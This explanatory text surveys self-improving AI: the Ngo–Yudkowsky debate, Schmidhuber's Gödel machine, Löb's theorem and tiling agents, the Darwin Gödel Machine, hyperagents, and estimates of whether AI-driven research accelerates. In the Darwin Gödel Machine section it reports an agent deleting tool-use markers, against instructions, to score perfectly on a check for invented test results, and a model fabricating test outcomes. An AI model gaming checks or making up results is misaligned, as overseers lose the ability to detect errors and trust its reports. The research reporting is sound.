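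Another criticism was that the account identifies agents by what they accumulate but doesn't explain which ways of thinking make them good at accumulating it. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to strengthen a planner. An agent may gather resources quickly because it started with many, because its environment is easy or because it plans well, and a designer can learn what to build only from the last case.

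### Whether strong planning needs self-improvement

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the importance of self-improvement for a different reason. In a 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, which they published as a transcript, he argued that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too much on recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses each improvement to itself to make further ones. In his view, the idea was powerful in the abstract, but deep learning had since produced capable systems without it. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was making a related mistake about consequentialism and underestimating how much other factors would matter before highly consequentialist AI arrived.

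Yudkowsky answered that consequentialism and self-improvement are very different ideas, and that consequentialism is much simpler. He saw little connection between them except that both belong to the same general picture of how minds work. He thought deep learning had not refuted his arguments about self-improvement, because using far more computing power was just another way to get capable systems, and it came first. He said he had always regarded self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was capable enough, not as the way it would reach human-level generality.

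Ngo replied that even a correct argument about self-improvement supports a forecast only if nothing else makes self-improvement less relevant first. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such premises openly.

Ngo suggested that people can pursue goals in environments very unlike those they evolved in only because they can reflect on how they pursue goals, or because the new environments are still similar enough to the old ones. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought that human goal pursuit extends to new situations because the pattern behind it is simple, and that reflection doesn't help unless the pattern already generalises.

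If Yudkowsky is right, a planner could become strong across many domains before it does anything to improve itself. He had similarly attributed AlphaGo's limits to its narrow subject rather than to a missing reflective part. The success of deep learning supports him to the extent that researchers, rather than the systems themselves, planned the improvements. His claim about why human planning generalises has less support. When Ngo pressed him for successful advance predictions from his theory, Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and human beings.

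## Systems that rewrite their own code

The agent in the upgrade model knew in advance how much each upgrade would gain. A program that rewrites its own code has to find this out. It can prove that a change is an improvement before making it, or it can make the change in a copy of itself and test the copy. Requiring a proof protects the program from changes that would ruin it, but useful proofs are very hard to find. Testing copies works on real programs, but a change can do well in a test through luck or cheating.

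### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more reward. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula can refer to itself. The initial program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, acts in the environment, while a proof searcher looks for better programs. The searcher starts from axioms that state:

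- how the hardware moves from one state to the next;
- what the initial program is, bit by bit;
- what is known about the environment, such as a set of probability distributions it might follow;
- what rewards the machine can get, and what its actions and computations cost;
- the goal, such as the expected total reward until the end of the machine's life;
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

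The machine can store all these axioms, because a program can contain a description of its own code. The search then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each can add axioms, apply rules of inference, read the machine's memory and propose a replacement program. The available instructions allow only valid steps, so every line of a proof is a theorem.
2. It checks whether the latest theorem says that, at some time $t_1$, switching to the replacement has a higher expected reward than continuing with the present program.
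3. If $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching for better replacements. Suppose it earns 1 unit per step and has 1,000 steps left. It has found a replacement that would earn 2 units per step, or 2,000 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If the present searcher would find a program earning 3 units per step after another 100 steps, waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 units. Switching is then worse, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it is better. A replacement that earned 2 units per step and kept the searcher running would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 units, so the machine might be able to prove that switching to it is better.

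Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. His theorem says that, if the axioms are consistent, making a proven switch has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. This is weaker than it sounds, because a far better program may exist that the searcher would never find or could never prove better. The axioms also have to be true, because a machine with a consistent but false description of its environment could prove that a harmful switch is useful.

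Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems also searches for proofs, but its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, provided the original searcher runs long enough to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. In phase $i$, it runs every program $w$ whose initial probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for $2^i P(w)$ steps. A 20-bit program has probability $2^{-20}$, so it gets one step in phase 20 and 1,024 steps in phase 30. By the end of phase 30, the searcher may have used about two billion steps in total. Before it gives a 100-bit program 1,024 steps in a single phase, the total could exceed $10^{33}$.

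This is still better than listing all proofs in order of length, because a short program can write a long proof. After a success, the searcher can also spend half its time on programs that begin with the one that worked, but it has to find the first proof without this help.

Some proofs are short. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts out as AIXI*tl*, with its enormous set-up phase, in an environment that rewards every press of a lever. It needs only a few axioms to prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the expected rewards with and without a code change, only to show which is higher. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to change the code.

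Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove whether most changes a system makes to its own code help. Their example is an AI agent that writes software with the help of a language model. Even a seemingly useful addition, such as a testing tool, may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the language model was trained.

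Some real improvements may also be unprovable in principle, because Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much in such cases either, but this overlooks that engineers routinely adopt improvements without proof because they worked in tests.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

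Proofs are especially hard when the new program will itself act on proofs. Researchers say an agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its essential properties, like tiles in a repeating pattern. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the main question as how the first agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is good. A is considering whether to build agent B, which uses the same rule and proof system but finds proofs faster.

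1. A cannot work out everything B will do. If it could, B's faster thinking would add little. A therefore has to approve B on general grounds. Reasoning of this kind about a smarter successor is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.
2. A can prove that B will do X only if T proves "X is good".
3. To conclude that B's actions will be good, A also needs the statement "if T proves that X is good, then X is good", for every X that B might do.
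4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S itself.
5. If T could prove the statement in step 3 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones.

A therefore cannot approve B merely because B will act on T's proofs, even if A has found no fault in B and B is in fact perfectly reliable.

Löb's theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove S. T fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" to T produces no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

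In Schmidhuber's view, one strength of the Gödel machine is that a proof justifying a switch to a new program also covers all the later switches that follow from it. This also makes such proofs difficult. If the new program will base its own switches on proofs in the same system, the machine cannot simply assume that the conclusions of those proofs are true. It can still approve particular changes if it can work out their consequences in another way.

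One partial solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If A's system is T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", A can trust a successor that uses T alone. Adding 100 such layers allows 100 generations of successors. But each generation has a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving agent needs.

A could instead check only that its successor will keep to actions that T proves good, without requiring a proof that those actions are good. A successor with the same rule easily passes this check. But the agents can never adopt a better proof system, and they now aim for provability as a substitute for their original goal.

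Unlimited trust would cause a different problem, which is another form of the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure someone eventually presses a button. If it trusts its successor's proofs completely, it can reason that the successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. It therefore leaves the button alone, and every later agent does the same, so no one ever presses it.

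Later work considers agents that reason probabilistically rather than by proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to these agents, though he did not show that they tile. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Earlier work on reflective oracles had also shown that an agent can hold consistent probabilistic beliefs about itself.

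### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run software. The agent's tools and instructions are ordinary Python code, so improving them is a coding task that the agent can attempt. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** Agents with high scores and few working descendants are the most likely choices.
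2. **Diagnose.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Modify.** The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent that has a score of $\alpha$ and $n$ working children is proportional to

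$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the system tries the two about equally often.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems in Python software projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also tested three simpler versions.

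| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly mattered. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that discarded them would have missed their descendants. The agents improved in practical ways, learning to replace a piece of text in a file without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

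The version in which the starting agent makes all the changes tests how much self-improvement helps. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so letting improved agents make the changes added 11 points. Improved agents also made fewer fatal mistakes. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version. But the full system also cost more. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for this version. Some of the extra money probably went on testing the larger number of working agents.

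The chosen agents' scores are also somewhat inflated. The Polyglot figures in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. This fits the optimiser's curse, because the system had picked that agent for its high score on a small set of tasks.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models and between benchmarks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the improved agent had almost no advantage after the same replacement, scoring 36.8% against the starting agent's 35.6%. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, but the agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

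The clearest failure came when Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to reduce invented test results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it hadn't, and made up the result. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record a special marker whenever it really used a tool, and checked whether the model was copying these markers into its own text. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the check no longer detected them. Another agent actually reduced the problem but scored lower. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

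The Darwin Gödel Machine does little plan search over its own code. It proposes one change at a time, without comparing the predicted results of many, and relies on actual test scores for selection. The agent has access to its own code and the records of its failures, which gives the system a rough self-model and makes its changes better informed than random mutations. The language model, the archive's rules and the way the system chooses parents never change.

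### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

Several later systems search differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This makes sense because the agent with the best score isn't always the best at producing improved versions. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned.

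A more fundamental limit is that the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its diagnosis step, which people wrote. Its design also relies on the assumption that agents get better at modifying themselves as they get better at their tasks. This is plausible for coding, but learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies the program, including the modifying part itself. The modifying part starts out very simple. It receives the number of rounds left and the locations of the code and earlier test results, and it may change anything in the program. The system otherwise works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

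Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, although they were not designed specifically for coding. They also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, two tasks where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless people adapted it. Some hyperagents wrote code that gave them a lasting memory and tracked which changes had helped.

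The best evidence that the hyperagents had become better at improving is a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents developed on paper reviews and robot rewards improve at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. The hyperagents still produced better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes the modifications. Gains also accumulated across runs. But the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

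*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent, an earlier program that modifies its own code while running, with hyperagents because both can edit their modification procedures. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a middle way between proof and ordinary testing, in which a system accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test and keeps the risk of error over all its changes within a fixed limit. Such a test would help against lucky scores, but not if the score measures the wrong thing, as it did when an agent removed the markers. The tests can also select only among things the unchanged language model can already do.

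### Whether the gains compound

A system can keep improving itself without improving any faster. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion might not follow, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last.

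They study the whole of AI research rather than one program. Better training methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better training methods. They measure the methods by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computation. Progress is self-sustaining in their sense if efficiency grows at an increasing rate even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In simplified notation, this requires

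$$r \cdot p \cdot c > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives $r = 1$.
- $c$ is how much capability rises with efficiency. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that $c$ is about 6.5. Doubling the efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.
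- $p$ is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

The product exceeds 1 if $p$ is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports that $p$ has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that value, doubling efficiency makes research about 50% more productive. With $r = 1$, productivity would have to double to keep progress at the same pace, so the rest of the increase has to come from more people and computing power.

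This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 10 per year instead of 3. With that figure and everything else unchanged, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold for $p$ would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of $p$. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They also think that $p$ has been increasing. In METR (2026), a note from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two members of the group call the calibration very loose and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

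The acceleration could also stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, but speeding it up further can never bring the total below 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar limit because it can keep improving its tools but not the language model that uses them. In AI research, experiments may be the slow part. By one estimate, they used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. A researcher with better ideas still has to wait for the results.

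The calculation leaves out another feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more money, which pays for more computing power. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower.

### What the laboratories have measured

Several organisations have published figures on how much AI contributes to research, but none of these figures measures $p$ directly. Four of the figures in the table appear in the review by Cunningham and colleagues. The share of code comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's report on its own engineering. The spending figure comes from an OpenAI chart reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026).

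| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Productivity gain from AI, as reported by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic | Productivity gain reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | 80%, up from less than 5% before Claude Code |
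| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that coding agents use, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times as large |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher, February to late August 2026 | From almost nothing to about $600 |

The productivity figures are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clearer than the amounts. The extra code is real output, but eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if agents write longer programs than people would. OpenAI's two figures measure how much its researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it. Willison guesses that spending rose steeply in late July when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

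People also still make many of the decisions in this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that can write entire files on their own, and treats AI that fully builds its own successor as a further step. An agent could write most of a company's code while people choose which experiments to run, and those choices could then limit progress.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces and how much they spend on AI for research. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with extra capability. For example, a company could give some of its research teams a more capable model than it gives the rest, and compare how much progress the teams make with the same computing power.
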